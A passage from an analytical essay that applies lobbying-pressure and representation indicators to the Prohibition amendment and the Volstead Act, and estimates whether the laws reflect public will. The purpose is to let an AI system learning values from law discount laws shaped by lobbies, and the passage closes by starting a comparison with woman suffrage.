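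Other famous donors add little to the evidence. The Library of Virginia lists Henry Ford and Andrew Carnegie among the League's allies but gives no amounts. Time's *To Make a Better Country* reported that the retailer Sebastian Kresge promised $500,000, but that was for 1928, so counting it as evidence about 1919 would be relying on hindsight.

The money indicator compares the two sides, but outsiders in 1919 could see neither side's accounts. *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, a hostile magazine article from the Prohibition years, complains that the League never filed returns showing the sources of its income. The brewers hid their political spending too. The reading is unclear because one total is uncertain and the other is missing. Even complete accounts might not settle it, because a million dollars from one manufacturer would look the same in a total as a million dollars from a million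 churchgoers, although the churchgoers' donations would be evidence that many people wanted the law.

### Expected gains

Employers are the most plausible commercial sponsors, because they expected sober workers to produce more and cause less trouble. The clearest case is in Colorado, where miners at the Rockefellers' Colorado Fuel & Iron Company went on strike in 1913. In April 1914 the dispute led to the Ludlow Massacre, in which several strikers were shot dead and two women and eleven children died in a fire. Dighe reports that Rockefeller gave the Colorado League $5,000 in May 1914 and another $5,000 later that year to help pass a state ban. His son later told a correspondent that the gifts were "the outgrowth of our large business interests in the state". In 1916, when the Colorado law seemed at risk, the son wrote that keeping it mattered to his father's financial interests as well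 as to the state.

The business motive for the national amendment looks weaker. In January 1918 the Rockefellers' adviser Starr Murphy recommended a generous gift towards ratification on grounds of "morality and economic efficiency". Four years earlier he had told the League that the family had always greatly doubted that statewide bans were the best way to deal with drink. Rockefeller came from a strict Baptist family and had opposed alcohol long before he owned an oil company. Dighe concludes that much, if not most, of the family's support had religious roots. The business motive would have been harder to see without these private letters, which no detector could have used in January 1919.

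Employers also had no obvious shared expectation of large profits from sobriety. Dighe cites an 1898 federal survey in which most factories reported no ban on drinking, and only about 6% forbade all their workers to drink even off duty. Firms that expected sobriety to be very profitable could have imposed stricter rules themselves.

Several economists have looked for interest-group gains statistically. Roberts (2001) reviews their work in *Protecting the Public Welfare and Morals*, a doctoral thesis on Prohibition and political institutions. Hersch and Netter (1989) found that a measure of dry strength that included the Protestant share of the population helped to predict when states adopted prohibition between 1907 and 1919. This result fits interest-group influence and representation equally well, since a state with more Protestants probably also had more people who wanted a ban. Munger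 and Schaller put industrialists and bootleggers in the coalition behind the amendment. Bootleggers did stand to gain, but the indicator also requires that the people who expected to profit took part in the campaign, and the known donors are industrialists and churchgoers.

The expected gains were spread across nearly all employers, and the one family whose finances historians know well paid only a few per cent of the cost. This check raises no flag, though a tester concerned only with Colorado's state law might reasonably reach a different result.

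### Drafting the amendment and the Volstead Act

The drafting indicator is unclear for the amendment. According to ckbk, an online library of food writing, the League marched on Washington in 1913 and delivered a draft amendment to Congress, which became the proposal that the House voted on in 1914. Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas introduced a new version in 1917, and Congress then made changes, including a deadline for ratification and a year's delay before the ban took effect. The League's influence on the wording is clear enough, but the main prohibition fits in a sentence, and any prohibitionist would have written something like it. It was also common knowledge that the proposal came from the League.

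The Volstead Act supplied the definition of "intoxicating liquors" that the amendment lacked. Smithsonian magazine describes Wheeler as closely involved in writing the Act. Humanities says that its severity surprised many supporters of Prohibition. They had some reason to expect a milder rule, because the temporary wartime prohibition law of November 1918 had, by Humanities' account, banned the sale of drinks above 2.75% alcohol. The Volstead Act's limit of 0.5% was less than a fifth of that.

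The brewers may also have misjudged the danger. According to the Westerville Public Library, they expected lawmakers to exempt beer, so they fought less hard than the distillers. The amendment left "intoxicating liquors" undefined, which helped the drys because a legislator who wanted to close saloons and stop whisky could vote for the same text as one who wanted to ban all wine.

Still, anyone who followed the debate closely had warning of a beer ban. In July 1917, five months before the House passed the amendment, the Congressional Record (1917) printed a statement by William Jennings Bryan, the former Secretary of State and three-time presidential candidate. Bryan wrote that it was too late for the makers of beer and wine to save themselves by promising reform or breaking with their associates, and that the whole firm of "Barley-Corn, Gambrinus & Bacchus" (spirits, beer and wine) had to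 close. Congress also overrode Wilson's veto of the Act, which took two-thirds of each house, so Wheeler did not slip it past an unwilling Congress.

The two laws should therefore be assessed separately, and a test of the Act needs its own evidence date, 28 October 1919. On that evidence, the drafting indicator is a flag, because the lobby helped write the term that set the ban's scope, and some of the ban's own supporters thought it went too far.

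A discounting rule should also treat the amendment and the Act separately. The amendment is mainly evidence of what Americans thought about the liquor trade, while the Act is evidence of what they thought about weak beer. If a detector reported a capture probability of 0.3 for the amendment and 0.6 for the Act, and the earlier figures of 50% and 75% applied to both questions, the system would estimate 67.5% support for banning the trade and 60% for including weak beer in the ban. If it treated the two laws as one, it would get at least one of those figures wrong.

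### The brewers and the Senate inquiry

The liquor industry was the country's fifth largest and had been lobbying for decades, mostly covertly, as with the 1905 letter to Ohio brewers. Suffragists believed that the liquor interests were secretly working to deny women the vote, and they left a bitter account in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*. They compared the industry unfavourably with the slaveholders, who had at least fought their political battles in the open. The liquor interests, they wrote, made the acts of legislatures and parties look like the product of public opinion. The suffragists were political enemies of the brewers, so their account needs support from other sources.

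Two Senate inquiries that began in 1918 examined opponents of prohibition. The first concerned the National German-American Alliance, a federation of clubs that was a useful ally of the brewers. According to Resch and Schneer (2022), in *Policy Consequences of Civil Society*, the Alliance's leaders testified to congressional committees, urged immigrants to become citizens so that they could vote, and handed out translated sample ballots on which members could practise voting against prohibition. Early in 1918 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on revoking the Alliance's federal charter. Witnesses accused it of working for the Kaiser, and its leaders closed the central office before Congress voted to revoke the charter. The second inquiry, which opened on 27 September 1918 and ran into 1919, covered the brewers' own political activities.

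Smithsonian magazine treats these as a single investigation, which it says revealed that most of the Alliance's money came from brewers and that brewers had secretly funded the purchase of major newspapers in several cities. A detector relying on information publicly available in January 1919 would have found much better evidence of hidden money on the losing side than on the winning side. If its designer had set it to look for industries that covertly distort politics, it might have classified the amendment as the end of a case of capture.

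The hearings were part of an investigation of the Alliance that Wheeler had secretly started and helped to plan. "We are not willing it be known at present that we started the investigation," he told a colleague. His admission strengthens the flag on tactics, but it comes from a private letter, so the flag has to rest on the evidence from Ohio and the League's open threats to legislators, which are enough to support it.

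### Silencing the opposition

The Alliance's fate matters because German-Americans were among the best-organised opponents of Prohibition. Resch and Schneer ask whether the wartime campaign against them changed the result in Congress. The House voted on nearly identical amendments in December 1914, before the United States entered the First World War, and in December 1917, eight months after it entered. If German-American organisations had been keeping House members from voting for Prohibition, votes from districts where those organisations weakened should have shifted towards it.

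Resch and Schneer measured the strength of German-American organisation in each congressional district in three ways:

- Clubs: directories from 1914, 1916 and 1922 gave the number of German-American clubs. The 1914 edition lists more than 4,000, about a quarter of them singing societies, and most of their meetings involved beer.
- Newspapers: a national press directory gave the number of German-language editions published each week in 1913, 1916 and 1920.
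- Petitions: a database of petitions to Congress gave the number that German-American organisations had sent between 1895 and 1914.

They combined the three into an index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the measures vary together.

In the 1914 vote, members from better-organised districts were less likely to support Prohibition. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a 16-percentage-point fall in the chance of a dry vote, after allowing for the size of the German-American and urban populations and for the member's party, age and region. Resch and Schneer also divided the districts into four equal groups by German-American population. The fall was about 25 points in the second-highest group and 15 in the highest, with no clear effect in the other two. They argue that members with very few German-American voters could ignore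 them, while members with a great many would listen whether or not those voters had formed clubs. Organisation therefore mattered most in between, where a member might vote either way.

In October 1917, with the country at war, Congress required German-language papers to file English translations of their political and war coverage, and the Post Office could withdraw mailing rights from papers it suspected of disloyalty. The Justice Department enlisted citizen volunteers to look for disloyal Germans. Mobs forced people to buy war bonds, and in April 1918 a mob lynched Robert Präger, a German immigrant, in Illinois. A jury acquitted the killers after 45 minutes. The number of German-language newspaper editions fell by 56% between 1913 and 1920, and the number of clubs fell by 51% between 1914 and 1922.

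Humanities quotes a League pamphlet that also attacked the liquor trade as "un-American, pro-German" and "treasonable", and reports that people who doubted Prohibition kept quiet for fear of looking disloyal. In 1914 several members of Congress had defended Prohibition's opponents by describing orderly German families drinking beer together, but Resch and Schneer find that such speeches had almost vanished by December 1917.

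To measure the effect on votes, they compared the same districts in 1914 and 1917. In the second-highest population group, a one-standard-deviation fall in the index was associated with a rise of about eight percentage points in the chance of a dry vote. They also took the statistical model fitted to the 1914 vote, changed only the measures of organisation, and found that 30 districts switched from a predicted no to a predicted yes. Counting only districts where the model had correctly predicted both votes reduced the number to 11.

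### Nine votes in the House

The House passed the amendment by 282 to 128. It needed two-thirds of the 410 votes cast, or 274, so it would have failed by 273 to 137 if nine supporters had voted no. Even the lower estimate of 11 switches would have been enough to defeat it, with a result of 271 to 139.

However, Resch and Schneer's model predicts only whether a member voted yes, so it treats voting no and staying away as the same thing. The two affect a two-thirds vote differently. A supporter who stays away lowers both the yes total and the number needed, so it would have taken 27 absences alone to defeat the amendment. With 11 members withholding support, it would have failed only if at least eight of them had voted no. That seems likely, since by Resch and Schneer's count, 194 of the 228 members who did not support Prohibition in 1914 opposed it outright.

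A bigger difficulty is that the estimate requires the state of German-American organisations in December 1917, and there is no directory for that date. To compare the two votes, Resch and Schneer drew straight lines between the years for which they had data. The average district had 9.6 clubs in 1916 and 4.8 in 1922, so this gives about 8.8 in 1917, a loss of only 8% in a year. They argue that this understates the damage, since the worst pressure came in 1917 and 1918. They may be right, but much of the pressure, including the Präger lynching and the charter hearings, came after the House had voted.

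The 1916 elections are a rival explanation to wartime suppression. Of the 350 districts with comparable boundaries, 80 withheld support in 1914 and voted yes in 1917. In 49 of those 80 the member was new, and nearly all the new members would have won their seats by November 1916, before the country entered the war. Suppression could have affected how they voted in office but not their election. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* credits the League and its allies with securing the two-thirds majorities in those elections, and Wheeler later said that the League knew on election night that Congress would submit the amendment. In the other 31 districts, the same member was present for both votes and changed sides. For suppression to have decided the 1917 vote, it would have to explain nine of those changes, or fewer if it also swayed some of the new members.

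Resch and Schneer (2026) address another weakness in a revised version of the paper. Districts with many German clubs might have contained more people who liked beer, so the revision adds a measure of prewar opinion on prohibition in each district. With those preferences held fixed, organisation still mattered in 1914, most of all in evenly divided districts. The decline in organisation now accounts for 16% to 37% of the votes that Prohibition gained. If that refers to the official gain of 85 votes, from 197 to 282, the range is about 14 to 31 votes, still above nine. The study is still a working paper.

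The campaign against German-Americans more likely than not supplied the amendment's winning margin in the House in December 1917. Prohibition might still have come without it, since support in the House had grown considerably since 1914 and the League could have brought the amendment back within a year or two.

It is also unclear who applied this pressure. Governments and mobs did most of the damage to German-American organisations, and the League made use of it. The brewers had given the Alliance money, so its collapse was partly the collapse of an industry lobby. But the brewers hadn't created the singing societies, whose members were citizens with a real stake in the outcome. Under a strict definition of capture, the League is responsible only for the part it caused. A system that learns values from law has a broader problem, because a lopsided vote is weaker evidence of what people want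 when one side can't speak safely, whoever silenced it.

None of the four pressure indicators would have detected this, because they all concern how hard groups pushed for a law. A detector that watched only the winning lobby could miss the disappearance of its main opponent, or even mistake the silence for agreement. The list needs a fifth indicator, silenced opposition, which checks whether organised opponents lost the ability to campaign while the law was under consideration. A detector could not have used Resch and Schneer's estimates, which rely on directories from 1920 and 1922, after the evidence date. It could have used the translation law, the newspaper closures, the end of the Alliance and the Präger trial, which were all public by January 1919, and on that evidence the new indicator's reading is a flag.

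| Pressure indicator | Main evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | The League openly rewarded and punished politicians on one issue, as Herrick found in 1905 | Flag |
| Money | The League spent about $2.5 million in a year, mostly from small gifts; the brewers' total is unknown | Unclear |
| Expected gains | Employers in general hoped for sober workers; the Rockefellers paid a few per cent of the League's costs | No flag |
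| Drafting: Eighteenth Amendment | The League supplied a draft in 1913; Congress revised a short and widely debated text | Unclear |
| Drafting: Volstead Act (evidence to 28 October 1919) | Wheeler helped to write it; the 0.5% limit surprised many supporters | Flag |
| Silenced opposition (added) | Wartime laws and mobs broke up German-American organisations that opposed the ban | Flag |

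## Checking whether legislators followed their voters

The representation indicators test whether legislators voted as their constituents wanted. If they did, the League's threats would matter less. For most laws, a tester would have to guess what constituents wanted, but by January 1919 several million Americans had voted directly on prohibition in their own states.

### The state referendums

Beienburg's *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924* lists each state's ban and how the state adopted it. Of the 48 states, 32 had a ban on 16 January 1919. Voters had approved it in 23 of them, and the legislature had acted alone in the other nine, six of which were Southern. Three of the 23 popular votes date from the 1880s. The state results that Roberts gives for the other 20 add up as follows.

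| Years | States that voted for a ban | Dry votes | Wet votes | Dry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907–1912 | Oklahoma, North Carolina, West Virginia | 408,918 | 254,277 | 62% |
| 1914 | Virginia, Oregon, Washington, Colorado, Arizona | 576,409 | 476,216 | 55% |
| 1915–1916 | South Carolina, Idaho, Montana, South Dakota, Michigan, Nebraska | 800,373 | 581,401 | 58% |
| 1917–1918 | New Mexico, Nevada, Ohio, Wyoming, Florida, Utah | 601,615 | 498,691 | 55% |
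| Total | 20 states | 2,387,315 | 1,810,585 | 57% |

The total overstates dry support because it includes only votes that the drys won. Beienburg notes defeats in California and Vermont in 1916, Iowa and Ohio in 1917, and Missouri in 1918. Ohio approved a ban a year after refusing one, and the table includes only the second vote. However, in Minnesota in 1918, most people who voted on the question supported a ban, but it failed because the state required a majority of all ballots cast in the election. There is little recent evidence from the industrial Northeast. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had voted in 1889, when support for a ban was 38% and 39%.

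A county's dry share may exaggerate how many residents wanted a ban, because turnout among wets varied. *Access to Saloons, Wet Voter Turnout, and Statewide Prohibition Referenda, 1907–1919* (2008) compares county results and finds that the most important factors were how close people lived to a saloon and how many of them were immigrants or belonged to ritualistic churches. Both affected the results mainly by changing how many wets voted. Drinkers whose counties had closed their saloons years earlier presumably had less to lose from a state ban and were more likely to stay home. The votes of 1917 and 1918 also took place while German-Americans, who were mostly wet, were under wartime pressure.

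Only 23 states had a voter-approved ban in force, 13 fewer than ratification needed, so the amendment could not have passed without legislatures in states that lacked one. A tester should look in those states for a gap between legislators and voters. The 16 states with no ban of their own could have blocked the amendment, but 14 of them eventually ratified it. A state without a ban did not necessarily have a wet majority, as Minnesota shows.

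### Olson and Snyder's comparison of North and South

The closest study of that gap is Olson and Snyder (2021), *Dyadic Representation in the American North and South*. Olson and Snyder wanted to know whether dyadic representation, the match between a legislator and their district, depends on competition between parties. Democrats faced almost no opposition in the South during this period, so Southern politicians might have been freer to ignore their voters.

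They collected county returns from prohibition referendums, building on data from the economist Camilo García-Jimeno. The questions on the ballot varied. Some proposed a complete state ban, some restricted certain kinds of alcohol, and some offered "local option", which let each town or county decide for itself. For each district, Olson and Snyder took the simple average of the dry share in all the referendums held there during a given period. They then compared this score with two records of what legislators did:

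- in the US House, the proportion of votes on alcohol that the district's representatives cast on the dry side;
- in state legislatures, whether the district's member of the lower house voted to ratify the Eighteenth Amendment.

In both cases they found a strong relationship. The drier the district, the more often its legislators voted dry. They found no consistent evidence that the relationship was stronger or weaker in the South than in the North.

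In Broadstreet's *Prohibition, Parties, and Representation*, Olson suggests that primary elections explain the Southern result, because they let voters choose between a wet Democrat and a dry one. He quotes a newspaper report on a 1905 local primary in North Carolina whose two tickets were generally called "wet" and "dry". Northern voters may have needed primaries too, because a candidate's party didn't help them predict his vote on Prohibition. House Democrats supported the amendment by 140 to 64 and Republicans by 138 to 62, which is 69% in each case (García-Jimeno 2016). Olson adds that Prohibition was unusually easy to follow and had been in the news for decades, so legislators may track their voters less closely on more complex laws.

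This is good evidence against the crudest account of capture, in which the League dictated votes regardless of what the district thought. If Wheeler had controlled Congress, members from wet districts would have voted dry about as often as members from dry ones. But it doesn't show that legislators did what most of their constituents wanted. A strict version of the test would use only the roll calls up to 16 January 1919, since some legislatures ratified later.

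### Why responsiveness is not majority agreement

Political scientists measure representation in two main ways. Responsiveness is how steeply the chance of a yes vote rises with support in the district. It is the slope β in the equation

chance of a yes vote = α + β × district support

Congruence is the share of legislators who vote as most of their constituents would. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, points out that neither congruence nor responsiveness implies the other. The slope describes differences between districts. A legislature can reflect those differences accurately and still be much drier than the public, because its overall support for Prohibition also depends on α.

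Suppose there are three districts of equal size, where 40%, 50% and 60% of voters are dry. Here are two legislatures they might elect.

| Dry share of voters | Chance of a dry vote, tilted legislature | Chance of a dry vote, neutral legislature |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Average: 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In both legislatures, ten more points of dry support raise the chance of a dry vote by 15 points, so the slope β is 1.5. The legislatures differ only in α, which is 0 in the tilted one and −0.25 in the neutral one. The public is evenly split, but the tilted legislature votes 75% dry on average, enough to propose a constitutional amendment. A study that measured only the slope would rate the two legislatures as equally representative.

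Average congruence doesn't separate the tilted legislature from the neutral one either. The average excludes the tied district, which has no majority to follow. In the tilted legislature, the member for the wet district votes with the district's majority 40% of the time and the member for the dry district does so 90% of the time, an average of 65%. In the neutral legislature, both do so 65% of the time. The tilt shows in the direction of the mismatches, most of which favour the drys. A capture detector should therefore count separately how often members from wet districts voted dry and how often members from dry districts voted wet.

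Slopes also mislead in practice. Matsusaka took 33 recent state laws that citizens had challenged in referendums and compared 4,192 votes by legislators with the results in their own districts. Congruence, the share of votes that matched the district majority, was 66% overall. When he calculated both measures for each chamber and each law, responsiveness (the slope) explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence. Congruence was only 49% for laws that voters repealed and 80% for laws they upheld, yet the slope was steeper for the repealed laws (3.20 against 2.69).

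These results also give a rough baseline for how often legislators vote against their districts. In Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, about a third of the sampled votes did so, although he expects a lower rate for laws that nobody challenges. He attributes most of the mismatches to legislators' own beliefs. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's view, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators also misjudge what their voters think. A detector that attributed every mismatch to a lobby would therefore raise many false alarms.

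Olson reports that the relationship between districts and ratification votes resembled the one for the House, but that overall support for ratification was much higher. Both a tilted legislature and dry majorities in most districts would produce this pattern. If every district were 57% dry and every member followed the majority, for example, the vote would be unanimous. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to know how many districts had dry majorities. But a score of 50% in the referendum data does not mean that half the district wanted the amendment. Someone who voted for local option might well have opposed a national ban, in which case the score overstates support for the amendment.

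### Counting the counties in Iowa

Iowa allows a fairly direct comparison between legislators and their voters. Its legislature had banned saloons by ordinary statute starting in 1916, then proposed adding prohibition to the state constitution. Ryan, in *Supporters and Opponents of Prohibition*, reports that the Iowa House approved the proposal in 1917 by 100 to 5 and the Senate by 45 to 3. That October the state's men rejected it by 214,636 to 213,747, a margin of 889. More of them voted on it than voted for governor the following year, so they had not overlooked the question. In January 1919 the legislature ratified the federal amendment anyway, by 86 to 13 in the House and 42 to 7 in the Senate.

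The state prohibition proposal won a majority in 55 of Iowa's 99 counties. The House had 108 members. If every county elected at least one, at most 64 members came from counties that had voted dry, so at least 22 of the 86 votes for ratification came from members whose counties had voted against state prohibition. At most 13 members from dry counties voted against ratification, and probably far fewer did. About 56% of the counties had voted dry, while 87% of the House members who voted supported ratification.

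Some of this has innocent explanations. Iowans elected a new House in November 1918, and opinion may have changed in the 13 months since the referendum. Some of the men who voted no in 1917 may have been content with the existing statute and seen no reason to make it harder to change, though they would have had the same reason to oppose a federal amendment, which is even harder to undo.

Missouri's voters rejected a state ban in 1918, and the legislature ratified the Eighteenth Amendment the following January. California's legislature ratified it the same month, a little over two years after the state's voters rejected prohibition. These cases show that a referendum defeat was no great obstacle to ratification, but statewide results don't show how individual legislators' votes compared with those of their districts.

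### Who could not vote

Limits on who could vote affected the size of the referendum totals. South Carolina's voters approved prohibition in 1915 by 41,735 to 16,809 (71% dry), and Idaho's did so in 1916 by 90,576 to 35,456 (72% dry). South Carolina had about four times as many people as Idaho but fewer than half as many voters in its referendum. Some of the difference is because Idaho's vote coincided with a presidential election. Much of the rest is because women could vote in Idaho, while South Carolina excluded women and nearly all its Black citizens.

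Olson states that the South's representatives answered to the citizens whom their states still allowed to vote. Roberts reports that the Anti-Saloon League itself believed most African Americans opposed prohibition. If the League was right, Southern referendums overstated dry support among adults as a whole. Suppose 60% of a state's white voters were dry, and Black adults made up 40% of the population and would have voted 35% dry. A legislator who voted dry would have followed the majority of his voters, but only 50% of the state's adults would have supported prohibition.

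The exclusion of women probably had the opposite effect. Schulten (2021), in *Make the Map All White*, notes that the suffrage movement was at first strongest in the West and the prohibition movement in the South, so women could not vote in many of the driest states. People at the time expected women's votes to help the drys. The Sangamon County Historical Society's *Prohibition referendums in Sangamon County, 1908-17* describes the lack of women's votes as a drawback for saloon opponents in that Illinois county in 1908, although the opponents still won the countywide count by two votes. In Iowa, the counties where men had most strongly supported woman suffrage in 1916 were also among the driest in 1917. This is evidence of men's opinions, not women's, but the state amendment lost so narrowly that it would have passed if as many women as men had voted and 50.2% of the women had voted dry.

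Women were about half of all adults, and Black Southerners were less than a tenth of the population. If women leaned even moderately towards prohibition, including everyone in the electorate would probably have raised the dry share nationally, while perhaps lowering it in parts of the South. Votes from the restricted electorate may therefore have understated public support for the amendment, although critics cite the restriction as evidence that the public opposed it.

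### Rural seats and the 1920 census

State legislatures often gave small rural counties more seats than their population justified. Iowa gives a rough idea of how much this helped the drys. Its voters split almost evenly, but 56% of its counties had dry majorities. A House with one member for each county would therefore have had a modest dry majority if every member had followed his county, but not a vote of 86 to 13. Farming and urbanisation also explained little of the difference between counties. Ryan finds that the share of people living on farms explained less than 3% of the variation in the county vote and urbanisation less than 6%, while German ancestry explained 58%. But Iowa had no city like Chicago or New York, and extra seats for rural counties may have helped the drys more in states that did.

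A common claim is that the drys hurried the amendment through before the 1920 census could move House seats from the countryside to the cities. The motive is plausible, because House seats in 1917 still reflected the 1910 census, cities were growing, and the amendment passed the House with only eight votes to spare. The pace was certainly fast. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig 1979) dates the League's first public appeal for an amendment to November 1913, about five years before ratification.

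The timing alone is weak evidence of motive, however. The drys had just made large gains in the 1916 elections, and any movement that finally has two-thirds of Congress has reason to act at once. New House seats would not have affected ratification either, because the state legislatures decided that, and a census does little to change a legislature that guarantees each county a seat. To accept the claim, a tester should want a statement by a dry leader, made before the vote of December 1917, that the census was the reason for haste. (As it turned out, Congress did not redistribute House seats until after the 1930 census, but nobody could have counted on that.)

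Voting power was plainly unequal in 1919, and some citizens had none, so the voting-weight indicator flags Prohibition. It would also flag every other law that Congress passed in those years, including laws that no organised group had sought, so it can't help a detector pick out the captured ones. The indicator is better treated as a reason to be less certain about what any law of the period shows about public opinion.

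### Ratification without a popular vote

The procedure indicator flags cases where supporters chose a route that kept the question away from voters. Congress sent the amendment to state legislatures rather than to elected conventions, which would have given voters more say, but it had done the same with every earlier amendment. The drys had also shown that they were willing to put the question to voters. By Roberts's account, ten of the 20 popular votes from 1907 to 1918 were initiatives, measures that citizens put on the ballot by petition. He also finds that prohibitionists generally preferred state constitutional amendments, which usually went to the voters, to ordinary statutes, which legislatures could pass alone. The indicator therefore raises no flag on the evidence available by 16 January.

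The dispute over procedure sharpened within days. On 23 January 1919 a newspaper in the Illinois News Index reported that opponents might seek popular votes on ratification in about a dozen states, and that the League was arguing that the Constitution made this impossible. Some supporters of enforcing the ban also wanted a popular vote. An editorial in The Nation's *January 16, 1919*, written after the amendment had become law, calls for a national referendum and predicts "overwhelming approval". Its author thought a popular vote was necessary because the legislatures were full of cowardly politicians who had voted against their own beliefs.

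Ohio held such a vote. In November 1918 its voters approved a state ban by 463,654 to 437,895 and gave themselves the right to review the legislature's decisions on federal amendments. The legislature ratified the Eighteenth Amendment on 7 January 1919. Opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and on 4 November 1919 voters rejected ratification by 479 votes, 500,450 to 499,971, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Ratification of Eighteenth Amendment (Prohibition) of U.S. Constitution Referendum (1919)*.

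George Hawke had sued Ohio's secretary of state, Harvey Smith, to stop the referendum. The Ohio courts ruled against him, but on 1 June 1920 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Hawke v. Smith*, and Ohio's ratification stood. Article V of the Constitution requires amendments to be ratified by "legislatures", which the justices took to mean the representative bodies that make a state's laws, not its voters. Ohio had argued that its voters shared in the power to legislate. The Court answered that a legislature ratifying an amendment is expressing the state's assent, not making a law. The power to ratify comes from the federal Constitution, so a state cannot add a popular vote to the process. The Federalist Society notes that the decision was unanimous. The amendment would have survived the loss of Ohio, because far more than the required 36 states had ratified it by then.

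Both the vote and the ruling fall after the evidence date, so the detector cannot use them. In January 1919, Ohio's legislature appeared to have followed its voters, who had approved a ban two months earlier. Whoever draws up the answer key may use the later vote, but should read it alongside the other liquor questions on the same ballot. Ballotpedia's *1919 ballot measures* shows that Ohioans refused to repeal their own state's ban, by 496,876 to 454,933, and also rejected a law to enforce it, by 500,812 to 474,078. Beienburg adds that a proposal to permit drinks of up to 2.75% alcohol narrowly failed. Some tens of thousands of voters apparently wanted to keep prohibition in Ohio without imposing it on the whole country or enforcing it very strictly. An AI system would miss that distinction if it treated ratification as a simple measure of support for banning alcohol, or the November vote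 as a simple rejection.

### When pressure and representation disagree

| Representation indicator | Main evidence to 16 January 1919 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct votes: US House | Members from drier districts voted dry more often; how many went against a district majority is unknown | Unclear |
| Direct votes: ratification | At least 22 Iowa House members probably voted against their counties; Missouri and California ratified after voters had refused a state ban | Flag, though 23 other states had voter-approved bans |
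| Voting weight | Southern states excluded most Black citizens, many states excluded women, and rural counties often had extra seats | Flag, but one that every law of the period shares |
| Procedure | Congress used the normal route, and drys often sought popular votes in the states | No flag |

The pressure indicators clearly flagged both the tactics and the silencing of opposition. The representation indicators gave weaker flags, and the one for ratification rests mainly on a few states. The wider definition of capture requires both a gap between the law and public wishes and an organised group that caused that gap, so counting or averaging the flags is not enough.

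The detector should therefore estimate the probability of a gap from the representation indicators, estimate the probability that a group caused any gap from the pressure indicators, and multiply the two. For the amendment, the chance that opponents outnumbered supporters in January 1919 seems close to even, or about 0.5. The drys won most of the statewide votes and the missing women's votes probably leaned dry, but some of the largest states hadn't voted for decades. If there was a gap, organised pressure is a likely cause, but legislators' own convictions and the war are also serious candidates, so a reasonable estimate is 0.6. The probability of capture is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Both inputs are rough judgements, and another tester could reasonably move either by 0.2.

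This method keeps strong lobbying from counting against a law that the public wanted. If the referendums had shown dry majorities in nearly every district, the first probability would be close to zero, and evidence about Wheeler's methods could not raise the product much. The first probability is also more useful for an AI system learning values. A law that most people opposed misrepresents their values even if no lobby was responsible, for instance because legislators honestly misjudged their voters. The discounting rule should therefore use 0.5 instead of 0.3. With the earlier figures of 50% and 75%, this lowers the estimate of public support from 67.5% to 62.5%.

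Most laws never go to a referendum, so a detector will usually have much less evidence about representation than it has here. It should then report a wide range for the first probability. If it treated the missing evidence as a sign that legislators followed their voters, it would clear almost every law. It also shouldn't substitute the pressure indicators for the missing evidence, because that would flag almost every law with an effective lobby behind it.

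## Running the same checks on woman suffrage and on repeal

The tactics indicator flagged the Eighteenth Amendment because the Anti-Saloon League punished politicians who crossed it. The flag is weaker evidence of capture if the indicator also flags many laws that nobody captured. Suppose a tester starts with a 30% chance that a group captured some law, then learns that a lobby punished legislators over it. If 90% of captured laws and 20% of other laws show this sign, the chance of capture rises to 66%. If 80% of other laws show it, the chance rises only to 33%. The tester can't determine from Prohibition alone which case is closer to the truth.

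The Nineteenth and Twenty-first Amendments make good comparisons. The Nineteenth forbids the states to deny anyone the vote because of sex. It went through Congress and the state legislatures at almost the same time as Prohibition, after an equally disciplined national campaign, and the country has never repudiated it. The Twenty-first repealed Prohibition, so it shows how the indicators respond when the same dispute goes the other way. The evidence date is 18 August 1920 for the Nineteenth, when Tennessee completed its ratification, and 5 December 1933 for repeal.

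### Organised pressure for woman suffrage

The suffrage movement began in 1848. According to the National Archives, its leaders drew on the antislavery movement's experience of petitioning, fighting elections and lobbying legislatures. By the 1910s the largest group, the National American Woman Suffrage Association, had a national headquarters and a single strategy under its president, Carrie Chapman Catt. In 1918 it campaigned against four senators who opposed the amendment, and two of them lost. The League had campaigned in much the same way in Ohio, so the tactics indicator flags both amendments.

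The money indicator is unclear again, because nobody has complete accounts for both sides. But the suffragists relied on one rich backer at least as much as the League did. Miriam Leslie, a magazine publisher, left most of her fortune to Catt for the cause, and Catt eventually received about $1 million, more than twice what the Rockefellers are known to have given the League by March 1919.

Judged by who drafted the amendment, the evidence of capture appears stronger for suffrage than for Prohibition. Leaders of the suffrage movement supplied the text, a senator introduced it in 1878, and Congress approved the same wording 41 years later, whereas it revised the Anti-Saloon League's draft of the Prohibition amendment. The innocent explanation is that the suffragists copied the form of the Fifteenth Amendment, which had banned racial discrimination in voting, so there was little to revise.

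The check for expected gains does not flag woman suffrage, because no small group expected to profit from it. The drys did hope that women's votes would help them win future elections, but a mass movement's hope of winning elections is not a concentrated gain. According to the Oregon Secretary of State, opponents of suffrage stoked fears that it would mean the end of alcohol. That prospect gave the brewers a reason to fight both amendments and the Anti-Saloon League a reason to want women to vote.

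The silenced-opposition indicator flags suffrage as well as Prohibition. *Woman Suffrage in the Progressive Era* (McDonagh and Price 1985) analysed how men voted in suffrage referendums in six states between 1910 and 1918. Support came most reliably from Protestant and northern European communities, except Germans. German ancestry was the best predictor of opposition to prohibition in Iowa's counties, so wartime pressure on German-Americans weakened an important group of opponents of both measures. The suffragists used the war too. Four days after the country entered it, Catt said that the Republic faced a severe test of loyalty and that its women were ready.

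### Men's votes on votes for women

Suffrage had a weaker record in state referendums than Prohibition. A list by Polhill and Garrett shows that the men of Ohio, Nebraska and Missouri rejected it in 1914. Iowa, South Dakota and West Virginia also rejected it in 1916. Oregon voted on it six times before it passed in 1912, and Kansas approved it that year by only 10,787 votes, according to Infoplease. Results later improved. New York approved it in 1917, and Michigan, Oklahoma and South Dakota did so in 1918. By the National Archives' count, women had won the vote in 15 states by 1918, 21 short of the 36 needed to ratify a federal amendment. Prohibition had 23 voter-approved state bans, 13 short of that threshold.

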